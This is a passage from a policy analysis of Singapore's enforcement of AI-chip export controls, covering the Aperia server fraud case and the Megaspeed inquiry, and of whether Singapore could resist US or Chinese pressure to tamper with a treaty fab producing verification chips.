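Most American restrictions on AI chips are unilateral, meaning that no international group agreed to them. The minister Tan See Leng told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce such controls. He still expected companies to take them into account where they applied, and said the government did not condone using a connection with Singapore to evade them. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025) quotes his full answer. Singapore Customs sent companies a circular to the same effect in April 2025. Chambers' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies* connects the circular to growing international attention to these controls.

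Singapore's policy moved closer to American policy in November 2026, when its prime minister said that the country was working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He repeated that Singapore did not enforce American controls itself. Wong (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the two governments are also arranging to share information. The prime minister did not say what American officials would be allowed to do in Singapore. They might only receive shipping records, or they might inspect companies themselves.

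China also has unilateral controls. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need its permission, but suspended the rule a month later. Singapore's stated policy would apply to Chinese rules as it does to American ones, and would look more even-handed if Singapore offered Beijing the same help with enforcement.

### Permits for a verification chip

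Whether a verification chip needs a Singapore permit depends mainly on what its cryptography does. The Wassenaar entry for encryption products, 5A002, covers chips that use strong keys to keep data confidential. For ordinary ciphers, a strong key is one longer than 56 bits, a threshold every modern cipher exceeds. The entry also covers lattice-based encryption, so a post-quantum design would still be covered. It excludes cryptography used only to sign data, prove a user's identity or show that a record is unchanged. Singapore's list uses the same code. Singapore Customs amended that entry, among others, in December 2025, so the designers would have to check the current wording.

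A processor that only signs records might therefore need no permit. A tap would probably need one, because it has to encrypt its logs to protect the inspected state's secrets. A signing processor that encrypts what it stores or sends would probably need one too.

Singapore Customs' *Individual Permit* requires the exporter of a controlled chip to obtain an individual permit, and the agency's *Scope of Control* (2026) requires the exporter to apply at least five working days before loading. A company that exports regularly can get a bulk permit instead. The basic requirement is the same for exports to the United States and China because it depends on the goods and their use, though officials can also consider who will receive them. A Singapore Customs undertaking form includes questions about whether the use is governmental and whether it is military, so a chip for an army data centre would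 count as military in either country.

The important differences between the two destinations come from foreign law:

| Item leaving Singapore | Singapore permit | Further clearance for the United States | Further clearance for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor that only signs records | Probably none | Probably none | Possibly a US licence |
| Tap or processor that encrypts data | Strategic goods permit | Probably none | Probably a US licence; possibly a Chinese import licence |
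| Unpublished design files for a controlled chip | Permit, even for email | Probably none | Probably a US licence if the files contain American technology |

The American licence requirement for shipments to China would come from the foreign direct product rule or from limits on particular Chinese companies. China also licenses imports of some commercial encryption equipment. The undertaking form makes Singapore's approval conditional on any clearance required by the importing or exporting country. This would clearly include a Chinese import licence, but it might not include an American one, because the United States would be neither the importer nor the exporter of a chip sent from Singapore to China. Customs could therefore approve a shipment that American law prohibited, but the foundry would probably refuse to send it.

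The Act also covers the electronic transmission of controlled technology, as Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions SGCO2025* explains. An engineer in Singapore would need permission before emailing the design of an encrypting chip to either capital. The international lists exempt information that is already public, so publishing the design would remove most of this paperwork.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying US-headquartered company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the rule to the risk of diversion. Verification chips made at 28 or 40 nm are far too weak to fall under it. But engineers who wanted to seal them in an enclosure with AI chips in Singapore, or test the two together,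 would probably need US permission to bring in the AI chips.

### The server case, from tip-off to 917 servers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI assistant that alarmed American investors and politicians. US officials began looking into whether it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third countries, including Singapore. Around the same time, Singapore's authorities received an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and perhaps further. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the tip did not come from any country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

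On 27 February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, both Singaporeans, were executives at Aperia, a Singapore technology company. Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. A week later prosecutors added a second charge against each man. They alleged that Woon and Wei had deceived two American server makers, Dell and Supermicro, about who would end up with the servers, and that Li had told Supermicro his own company would use them. Li's second charge concerned access to a bank account. By then, Chua reports, investigators had seized 42 phones and computers.

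Prosecutors told the court on 13 March that the alleged offences involved more than US$390 million. About US$250 million of this concerned Woon and Wei, according to Chambers. Neither figure measures how many chips reached China.

Prosecutors brought the next charge more than a year later, on 2 April 2026, accusing Aperia International's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, of conspiring with Woon and Wei to deceive Dell. The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the police were investigating 22 people and companies for offences between November 2023 and February 2025. The maximum sentence for the alleged fraud is 20 years.

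In July the case widened to include four companies, Luxuriate Your Life and three members of the Aperia group (Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*). Prosecutors said that the Aperia executives had also deceived a third supplier, Asus of Taiwan. The police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. They allege that Wei put more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds into buying it. Wei now faces 11 charges. His lawyers said that he and the three Aperia companies would contest all the charges, and asked the authorities to take account of changing regulations in several countries (Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*).

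On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and charged two companies where he held senior posts, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of consenting to money laundering by the two companies. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. AsiaOne reports that the companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The police say Shi had reason to believe Aperia had obtained the servers by fraud.

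All of these are accusations. Reports up to late November 2026, 21 months after the first charges, mention no conviction or acquittal.

Police believe that companies in Singapore received servers from Dell and Supermicro and then exported them to Malaysia. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that investigators were trying to find out whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, and that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. American politicians suspect that China was the real destination of many such shipments, but the fraud charges do not depend on where the servers ended up.

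### Why prosecutors chose fraud

American rules require server makers to find out who will use their most powerful machines. According to the charges, the accused lied to a supplier about who would use the servers, which would be a crime in Singapore whatever the goods were. Prosecutors must prove that lie, but they do not have to prove that anyone broke American law or that a server reached China.

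This approach has practical advantages for Singapore. Much of the evidence is probably in emails and contracts that its own police can seize. The maximum sentence is ten times that for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. The government can also help stop diversion while truthfully telling Beijing that it is applying its own law.

But fraud law covers only part of the problem. If a supplier knows where the servers are going, nobody has deceived it. A buyer might also tell the truth at the time of purchase and change its plans later, or make the false statement in another country. Chinese companies can avoid moving chips by renting computing time from a data centre abroad, which Singapore could charge as fraud only if someone had lied. The American rule of November 2026 tries to restrict such rentals (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access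 to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

Foundries face the same kind of deception as server makers. In January 2025 the United States added two Singapore companies, PowerAir and a subsidiary of the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, to its Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). TSMC had reportedly made a chip for Sophgo that matched one found inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. A treaty fab would be unlikely to face a false buyer, because its only customers would be the two treaty parties. The greater danger is an insider, such as an employee who secretly lends a mask to a foreign agent. That would not fit the pattern of the server charges, so prosecutors would need to use laws on theft, computer misuse or official secrets.

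### Sales billed to Singapore

Nvidia's accounts drew attention to Singapore before the server case did. Customers in Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in the quarter that ended in October 2024, more than those in any other country except the United States, according to *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026). Nvidia's revenue that quarter was about US$35 billion, so it billed these customers about US$7.7 billion. But Tan See Leng told parliament that the products Nvidia physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue, which would be less than US$350 million for that quarter.

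Most of the gap probably has an innocent explanation. International companies often buy through a regional office in Singapore and have the goods sent to data centres elsewhere, so an invoice is weak evidence of where a chip ends up.

The low delivery figure is only partly reassuring, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which install them and sell the complete machines. A chip that reached Singapore inside a Dell server might not appear in Nvidia's deliveries to Singapore, and the fraud case is about such servers.

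Singapore Customs has little chance of policing goods that companies buy through an office in Singapore but ship between two other countries. Treaty chips would be easier to control because they would all start in a known building in Singapore. Once the chips left the country, the authorities would again depend on information from abroad, as the Megaspeed inquiry shows.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company registered in Singapore. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to it. That month, American officials carried out a check at the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

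Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed separately. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a detailed account by the Ministry of Home Affairs, says that police and Customs began in February 2025 because they suspected false declarations about the purchase of servers. They did not learn that Washington was also interested in the company until 24 June, the day of the American check.

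The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. To find out whether someone had then sent them elsewhere, police needed records from other countries. They asked for information about Supermicro's part in the sales, but the company gave little help. Police raised the matter with American officials in July 2025, and from September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. The ministry says it has received only limited help.

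In February 2026 the police decided they lacked enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence connected with the declarations. They concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, and warned her for it. She left Singapore on 26 February, and the authorities barred her from returning. According to Wong, US intelligence agencies suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies it. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

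The inquiry was still open in late November 2026. It covers Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in Singapore since it began. On 23 November the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the order but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed says it does lawful business and complies with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

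### How Washington and Beijing might read the record

American officials could find much to approve of in Singapore's enforcement. Singapore opened its investigation without a foreign request, arrested executives of local companies and froze expensive property. Its officers took part in the check at Megaspeed. If Singapore's account is right, the United States was also to blame for some of the delay in that inquiry. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate about why Washington had not been more helpful and said that law enforcement agencies often had reasons for withholding information. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that she and the US deputy secretary of state agreed to keep talking.

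Washington's actions suggest that it is not satisfied with Singapore's enforcement. The November rule treats Singapore as a diversion risk, although Singapore had signed Pax Silica 11 months earlier. In March 2026, members of Congress had asked the Commerce Secretary to suspend export licences for advanced Nvidia chips to several countries in the region, including Singapore. The server case may also be small compared with the whole trade. The Online Citizen describes a separate US indictment involving a Southeast Asian company that bought about US$2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, more than six times the sum in the Singapore case.

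Singapore's refusal to adopt American controls as its own could somewhat reassure Chinese officials. The police also let Huang leave when they lacked evidence, even though American investigators were still interested in Megaspeed. This suggests that the police applied their own standard of proof.

Beijing could view Singapore's enforcement more suspiciously because of its results. Singapore has used fraud law to pursue the kind of trade that Washington wants to stop, and it has asked American agencies for evidence. American officers have already questioned a Hong Kong resident in Singapore. If the planned mechanism gives them regular access to companies and shipping records, China would want to know whether they could also track treaty chips on their way to Chinese data centres. It could reasonably ask for the same records, or for a rule that neither side gets such records outside the treaty.

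There is more evidence that Singapore is willing to act against wrongdoing than that it can detect it. It has prosecuted local executives, even though doing so somewhat hurt its image as an easy place to do business. But an anonymous informant exposed the alleged fraud at Aperia, and the police still could not say publicly where the servers had gone.

### Guarding chips, masks and designs

A treaty line making 1,000 wafers a month could fill the order for five million signing processors six times over in 15 months. If the police took that long to learn of a theft or substitution, a criminal trial might deter others but would not make the chips already installed trustworthy again. GlobalFoundries took longer, about 20 months, to stop its unlicensed shipments to SJ Semiconductor.

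The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar problem with nuclear material. It tries to detect a loss within roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, so it allows one month for separated plutonium and one year for low-enriched uranium. For treaty chips, the deadline for detecting a loss would be the time between manufacture and installation. Inspectors who counted wafers at every shift change would know of a missing box within hours, without needing a tip-off.

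Customs checks could not replace that counting. A permit shows that the exporter declared the goods and their destination, but a chip with a hardware Trojan can travel on a valid permit. The Malaysian route also shows that authorities in one country can see little of what happens to goods past the next border. Treaty chips should therefore go directly to the country that will use them, where officials from both sides can match each one to a list made at the fab.

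A forger would get less use from stolen chips than a smuggler gets from stolen servers, because nobody would accept signatures from a chip the parties had not registered. A thief could still take a stolen chip apart to look for weaknesses. Swapping in a different chip would be worse than theft, because inspectors might register a Trojan chip as genuine.

Masks are fewer and easier to count, but inspectors would have to compare a mask with the design again whenever it had been out of their sight. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act would help little, since a mask can be swapped without leaving Singapore.

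An inventory check cannot reveal that someone has copied a chip design, because nothing goes missing. Sending the design abroad without a permit may be an offence, but Customs cannot search encrypted email as it searches cargo. The safest course is to design the chip so that a rival with the full plans still cannot forge its signatures, and to keep only the keys secret. The foundry's manufacturing recipes are harder to deal with, because UMC or TSMC would not agree to publish them. A leak of the recipes would hurt the foundry more than the treaty, though it could help an attacker make a convincing copy of the chip.

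## Whether Singapore could refuse a great power's demand

Singapore could probably refuse an open demand from Beijing about a treaty fab. Refusing Washington would be harder, and Washington often would not need to ask, because it can directly pressure the companies that own the fabs or service their machines. The worst case is a secret request to alter the chips. Singapore's government might refuse, but the power that asked could then try to recruit someone inside the fab.

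### What Washington could take away

American companies had more than US$400 billion of direct investment in Singapore at the end of 2023, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The US government would find this investment hard to use as leverage, because it belongs to companies that would lose by moving it. Tariffs are easier to use. Since July 2026, about a third of Singapore's domestic exports to the United States have faced a 12.5 per cent tariff, according to Xinhua's *One-third of Singapore domestic exports to U.S* (2026). Washington imposed the tariff after an investigation into forced labour that covered 60 economies.

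In November the US Trade Representative proposed a further tariff of up to 20 per cent, which would fall to 10 per cent if the two countries reached a trade agreement (Xinhua, *Singapore disagrees with U.S. report on trade, proposed tariffs*, 2026). The US complaint this time is that Singapore's support for manufacturing creates excess capacity (Subhani, *US leaves door open to lower Singapore tariff deal*, 2026). Public consultation could delay the tariff until January (The Straits Times, *US moots tariffs of up to 20% on S'pore goods*, 2026).

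*Over $9 billion of S'pore goods affected by US tariffs* (Subhani and Lim, 2026) puts the value of Singapore's exports affected by US tariffs at about S$9.4 billion. A full 20 per cent tariff on all of them would come to S$1.9 billion a year, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of Singapore's 2024 GDP. But the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the effective rate on these goods would rise only from 7.8 to 10.3 per cent, which implies an increase of about S$235 million. Singapore could bear either sum. The negotiations matter more, because Gan has already said that a deal will involve compromises, and Washington could add a request about a treaty fab.

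Neither tariff covers semiconductors. 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*, explains that the November proposal excludes goods covered by Section 232, a separate national security law. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the United States has used that law since January 2026 to charge a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow range of advanced logic chips, exempting those used in American data centres. A verification chip made at 28 nm or above would probably not be subject to the 25 per cent tariff.

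That could change, because US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies committed to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Such a tariff would probably spare GlobalFoundries and hit Vanguard, which has no American fab. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early December the US government was threatening the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix in much the same way.

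Control over access to AI chips gives the United States stronger leverage over Singapore. The licence rule of November 2026 exempts American companies' data centres, so in Singapore it mainly affects non-American companies. Chinese companies there already needed licences. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May by BIS, the US export-control agency, confirmed that the agency applies this requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates.

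Within a day of the November rule, Singapore's digital minister met the head of BIS and agreed to work on "trusted access" to American technology, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies using the chips (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). Two weeks later a US under secretary of state, Jacob Helberg, called himself "very impressed" with the cooperation (The Business Times, *US 'impressed' with Singapore's export control cooperation*, 2026). Singapore gave Washington practical help without agreeing to enforce American controls itself, and it might try the same compromise over a treaty fab.

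Losing its defence relationship with the United States would hurt Singapore most. In January 2025 the US State Department counted more than US$8 billion of active government-to-government arms sales to Singapore. Singapore has ordered 20 F-35 fighters, with the first due around the end of 2026. They will depend on American parts and software for decades. Washington would be reluctant to withhold arms or support, because Singapore could respond by limiting American use of its bases.

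### What Beijing could take away

Singapore's goods trade with mainland China was about S$170 billion in 2024, some 13 per cent of its total. China could hold up shipments at customs or discourage its companies from using Singapore's port and banks. It could also threaten Singaporean assets in China. Temasek, the state investment company, had about S$78 billion there in March 2025, or 18 per cent of its S$434 billion portfolio. That is more than 40 times the highest estimate above for a year of the proposed American tariff. However, seizing any of it would frighten other foreign investors.

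The chip industry depends on Chinese customers too. NXP, VSMC's minority owner, gets roughly a third of its revenue from China. Beijing can hurt such companies without mentioning Singapore. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory company with large fabs in Singapore.

China's leverage takes longer to work than America's. A fab that loses its Chinese orders can keep running while it looks for other buyers, and VSMC already has more customers than it can supply. China also makes many of the materials that chipmakers use, but a treaty line would need so little of them that a foundry could store several years' supply of most.

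### What happened to Manus

Beijing has more direct ways to pressure companies with Chinese roots. Manus, an AI start-up that moved to Singapore before Meta bought it, seemed to have done all it could to leave China. Its parent once had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), it raised US$75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore.

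China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, still ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. From the beginning of June 2026, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that on 11 August Manus told some users it would delete everything they had generated since 29 December, the day Meta acquired the company. By September Manus was independent again, and its three founders were back in control. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Manus's future shareholders were still unsettled and that the Chinese company Tencent might become the largest.

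Moving to Singapore therefore did not shield Manus from a Chinese order, even after the deal had closed. Beijing had several possible sources of leverage over those involved. The founders are Chinese, so they had reason to worry about relatives and about travelling home, and some of the company's operations had stayed in China. Meta earned about US$18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024. Singapore's government does not appear to have resisted the order, and it had little reason to start a dispute over a private sale.

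A treaty fab would be harder for Beijing to reach in this way, because no Chinese founder would own it and its technology would come from outside China. The Chinese-owned packaging companies STATS ChipPAC and UTAC are in a position closer to Manus's. Beijing stopped an American company from acquiring Manus's technology, but it did not try to close Manus's business in Singapore or, so far, force it to return to China.

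### A rule for predicting refusal

A simple rule is that Singapore refuses when refusing costs it less than yielding. For a secret demand, the cost of yielding depends on the chance that the other treaty party finds out:

R < Y + pE

R is the harm the demanding power might do to Singapore for refusing, such as by raising tariffs, delaying chip licences or cutting trade. Y is the harm from yielding even if nobody ever learns of it. It includes the risk of further demands, since a government that has yielded once is open to blackmail. The probability of discovery is p, and E is the extra harm if Singapore is discovered. The largest parts of E would be the other power's retaliation, any penalties in the treaty, and the loss of companies and governments that use Singapore because they trust it.

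Rearranging gives the chance of discovery above which Singapore should refuse:

p > (R − Y) / E

Suppose refusing would cost Singapore S$3 billion, while giving in would cost S$1 billion, plus another S$20 billion if it were discovered. Singapore should then refuse if the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. These sums are invented, and nobody could put a reliable price on losing support for the F-35s. But the rule explains why the same government might reject a public demand and accept a private one. When everyone can see the demand and the answer, discovery is certain, so its full cost counts.

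The rule has two weaknesses. Ministers may care less about E than the country should, because discovery could come long after they retire. The decision may also fall to a foundry, which would weigh its own interests, and GlobalFoundries has far more to lose from angering the US government than from embarrassing Singapore.

The table applies this to four demands.

| Demand | Who would decide | When the other side would know | What would fail first |
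|---|---|---|---|
| Washington stops machine servicing or orders a halt | US officials, then toolmakers or the fab's owner | Within days | Machines with no backup, or the whole line under a halt order |
| Beijing wants designs or access to staff | Singapore's cabinet, UMC's managers or a single engineer | Soon if it asks officially; otherwise perhaps never | Secrecy of the manufacturing process |
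| Either wants a secret alteration | A few ministers and officials, or an insider | When a test or a leak exposes it, if ever | The reliability of the evidence |
| War cuts off UMC's and Vanguard's owners | Local managers, then Singapore's government | Immediately | Technical support, masks and money from Taiwan |

### If Washington stopped the machines

The US government can act quickly. According to Morrison Foerster, the November chip rule took effect three days after the government filed it, though the public has until 19 January to comment. American chip-equipment makers withdrew engineers from some Chinese chip factories within days after US export controls tightened in October 2022.

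The United States may also keep up its pressure when its own economy suffers. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK hynix, has struggled to get American approval for equipment for its fab in the Chinese city of Dalian. Lee reports that Solidigm has dropped plans to invest about US$45 billion in two plants in New York. Singapore is better placed than Dalian because the United States treats it as a partner. But a Singapore line that supplied chips to Chinese data centres would give American officials a reason to look at the line's equipment.

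The fab could run for some weeks on spare parts. It has only a few machines of some types, so once the spares ran out, one breakdown could hold up every wafer that still needed that type of machine. Since a wafer spends two or three months in the fab, the parties could lose most of a batch. An order to GlobalFoundries to stop work would halt production sooner. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the parties would at first lose the supply of new and replacement chips.

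Singapore would gain little by refusing to accept this. It could protest and tell the owner to continue, but the owner would still need the parts. Japanese and Dutch suppliers use enough American technology that they would probably follow US rules. Chinese toolmakers now sell many kinds of machine for mature nodes and could fill some of the gaps. However, installing these machines would take months of testing, and American inspectors would have good reason to distrust chips made on them.

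The main protection is that Washington could not stop the machines secretly, because Chinese inspectors would see them idle. Beijing could then suspend its side of the treaty the same week. Washington would therefore stop the machines only if it had already decided that it could do without the treaty, or if it wanted a dispute with China over it.

### If Beijing wanted designs or people

Singapore would probably refuse an official request for a foundry's secrets. Agreeing would break the owner's licences and could lead Washington to cut off access to chipmaking machines, so the harm from agreeing would be very large. The harm from refusing would be smaller. China could make trade difficult for a year or so, as it did around the time of the Terrex seizure, but that would show every foreign company in China that it wanted their suppliers' secrets.

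If the parties publish the design, Beijing would not need to ask for it. It would be more interested in the manufacturing recipes, the mask files and the names of the people who guard the line. UMC's managers have many of these, and they also run plants in Xiamen and Suzhou. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so Beijing could make a request to an engineer in Xiamen without going through Singapore.

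China's intelligence services have also recruited Singaporeans. In 2020, Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, pleaded guilty in an American court to working for Chinese intelligence. He had set up a fake consultancy and paid Americans, some with security clearances, to write reports. An engineer at a treaty fab might get a similar offer of consulting work without knowing at first who was paying.

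Neither capital's refusal or consent matters much in that case. Washington might hear of it only through its own spies, years later.

### If either wanted a secret alteration

A secret request is easier to refuse than a public one, because the power that made it cannot publicly say why it is punishing Singapore. It can still retaliate indirectly, for instance by leaving a licence application unanswered. The United States is more likely than China to ask Singapore's government, since the two governments already share intelligence. China would have more reason to approach an insider directly.

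The chance of discovery depends on how many chips the attacker changes. Suppose that inspectors take apart 50,000 chips chosen at random from five million, or one in a hundred, and always recognise an altered one. An attacker who used a changed mask for one whole wafer would alter about 2,155 working chips, and the sample would almost certainly include some of them. If the attacker swapped only ten chips after manufacture, the chance of catching at least one would be:

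1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

That is slightly under 10 per cent, so the rule would narrowly favour yielding in the invented example above. A real laboratory would miss some alterations, which lowers the chance further. But somebody could leak the secret, and the officials involved would worry about that for the rest of their lives. The CIA's ownership of Crypto AG stayed hidden from the public for about 50 years.

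Singapore's refusal would matter most for this demand, and it is also the hardest to predict. A handful of people would decide, and nobody outside that group could reward them for refusing. If Singapore complied and the other side found out, the other side would have to doubt every chip the fab had made and any finding of treaty compliance that relied on those chips.

### If war cut off Taiwan

The treaty might not survive a war between its two signatories. But a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could stop short of war, and both countries might then want to keep the treaty even as their other relations worsened.

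UMC's Fab 12i would be in an awkward legal position because it is a branch with no board of its own. Its managers could keep the machines running, but they would soon need decisions, payments and design files from Hsinchu. VSMC is a separate company in Singapore, and NXP could supply it with money and some expertise, but could not replace Vanguard's engineers or TSMC's support for the process. Singapore's Requisition of Resources Act lets the government take over property in an emergency, but it is unclear whether a production line for treaty chips would qualify, and the officials who took it over would not know how to run it.

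GlobalFoundries would be the least affected of the three because its headquarters are in New York State. Its fab would therefore be the most likely to continue, but it is also the one Beijing trusts least, and Beijing's trust in Washington would be at its lowest at that point.

Singapore would also have much larger worries than the fab, because the United States might want to use its ports and airfields and China would demand that it refuse. Both R and E would be higher than in any other case, and ministers would probably be willing to give up the fab to keep out of the fighting. Closing it would offend both sides, but less than letting one of them control it.

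### Does being useful protect Singapore?

The best reason to expect resistance is that Singapore's prosperity depends on trust. If Singapore secretly helped one power to corrupt the chips, it would put its banks, courts and data centres at risk as well as the fab. Wong seems well aware of this. *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* (Yew, 2026) reports that, after meeting China's premier in Beijing on 21 November, he told the press that companies' abuse of Singapore's trusted position to get around American controls was a "real concern". He also said that Singapore could not enforce those controls for Washington, so each government heard something it would not have liked.

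But a reputation for trustworthiness can also push a government towards yielding. Wong cited Singapore's standing as a trusted business hub as a reason to act against companies that evade American controls. American officials see Singapore as trustworthy when it helps with those controls, and they might present a secret favour involving a treaty fab as one more form of cooperation between friends.

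Both powers also use Singapore and would lose something by hurting it. This protects Singapore more against extreme measures than against moderate ones. The November licence rule spared American companies, so Washington could restrict other firms in Singapore without disrupting its own. The United States has had a trade surplus with Singapore for more than 20 years, Xinhua notes, but still included it on the list for new tariffs.

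A third argument is that nobody would gain much by seizing the fab. Harack and colleagues make a similar argument about a neutral data centre. If the design is public and each chip generates its own key, anyone who seized the building would gain only some rather old machines. This argument is convincing about open seizure, but it does not apply to secret alteration of the chips, which is valuable only while the victim still trusts them.

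Small states sometimes resist a great power's demands. In 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office under the name "Taiwanese". China blocked Lithuanian exports and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts, but Lithuania kept the name. It could resist partly because only about 1 per cent of its exports went to China. Singapore has much more trade with China to lose, though it has larger reserves and is more useful to Beijing.

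Singapore is more likely to be able to resist a demand from China than one from the United States. China can reduce Singapore's income, but a rich country can tolerate that for a while. The United States can stop the chipmaking machines, and Singapore has no other supplier that both treaty parties would accept. Foreign ownership also makes resistance harder, because even a determined cabinet would have to persuade executives abroad to share the risk.

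### Refusing openly and detecting infiltration

Singapore could refuse every demand from a great power and still host a corrupted fab, because refusing demands does not keep out infiltrators. Detecting them requires careful staff vetting and good counter-intelligence, which a government can lack even if it is willing to resist threats.

Singapore's record on keeping out hackers is mixed. In August 2017, hackers broke into the systems of SingHealth, the country's largest group of public hospitals, and went on to steal the personal details of 1.5 million patients, including the prime minister's. Staff stopped the theft only in July 2018, and a public inquiry later criticised how slowly they had recognised and reported it. A treaty fab would have tighter security than a hospital, but it would also face more capable attackers.

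Singapore is also cautious about naming the countries behind cyberattacks. In July 2025 the government announced that the group UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure. The security company Mandiant had linked the group to China, but Singapore's ministers did not name any country. That caution makes sense for a trading state, but a treaty host would have to be more direct, because the other party would need to know quickly who had tampered with the chips.

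An affair from 1960 shows that Singapore can refuse a great power, but also that a treaty partner might not hear about such an incident. The CIA tried to recruit an officer of Special Branch, Singapore's police intelligence service. He reported the approach, and the police set a trap and caught the Americans involved. Singapore was then a self-governing British territory, and its leader, Lee Kuan Yew, rejected an American offer of US$3.3 million to cover the matter up. But he disclosed the affair only in 1965, when he was angry with Washington for other reasons. After the State Department denied his story, he published a letter of apology from the US secretary of state.

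Singapore refused a great power's bribe and caught its agents, but other governments learned of this only about four years later. Singapore caught the agents because the officer they approached told his superiors, much as the police learned of the alleged server fraud from an anonymous tip. If an engineer had accepted the money instead, the authorities would have had nothing to investigate.

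## Treaty terms that would depend less on Singapore's resolve

A treaty could leave Singapore with far fewer decisions to make. If the United States and China must both approve every change to the chips, a minister or engineer who gives in to one side cannot do much for it before the other side notices. A stock of finished chips would also make a shutdown less urgent. But someone who altered only a handful of chips would probably still go undetected, and the United States could still stop the fab's machines if it chose to break the treaty.

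No government has negotiated such terms for a chip factory. Most of what follows adapts proposals for AI hardware and precedents from other fields.

### What Singapore's immunity law allows

The parties would first need a host-state agreement, in which Singapore promises certain freedoms to the treaty body, its site and its staff. Without one, the police could search the site and a court could order the body to hand over its records.

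Singapore makes such promises under the *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948* (Singapore Statutes Online). The president can grant immunities by order to an organisation whose members include Singapore and at least one foreign state. A body with only the United States and China as members would not qualify unless Singapore joined it or a minister published a notice adding it to a short list of other eligible bodies. The list contains the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the Bank for International Settlements and, since January 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A notice is quick, but a later minister could remove the body with another notice, so the agreement should rule that out.

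The Act's standard immunities suit an office better than a factory. They protect official archives and "premises occupied as offices", which might not include a production line that belongs to UMC. The police organisation INTERPOL has broader protection for its innovation complex in Singapore, which has operated since April 2015 (INTERPOL, 2025). The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (ICPO-INTERPOL) Order 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) bars public officers from entering the complex without permission from INTERPOL's secretary general or the complex's executive director. A similar order for a treaty fab could require permission from both sides' chief inspectors.

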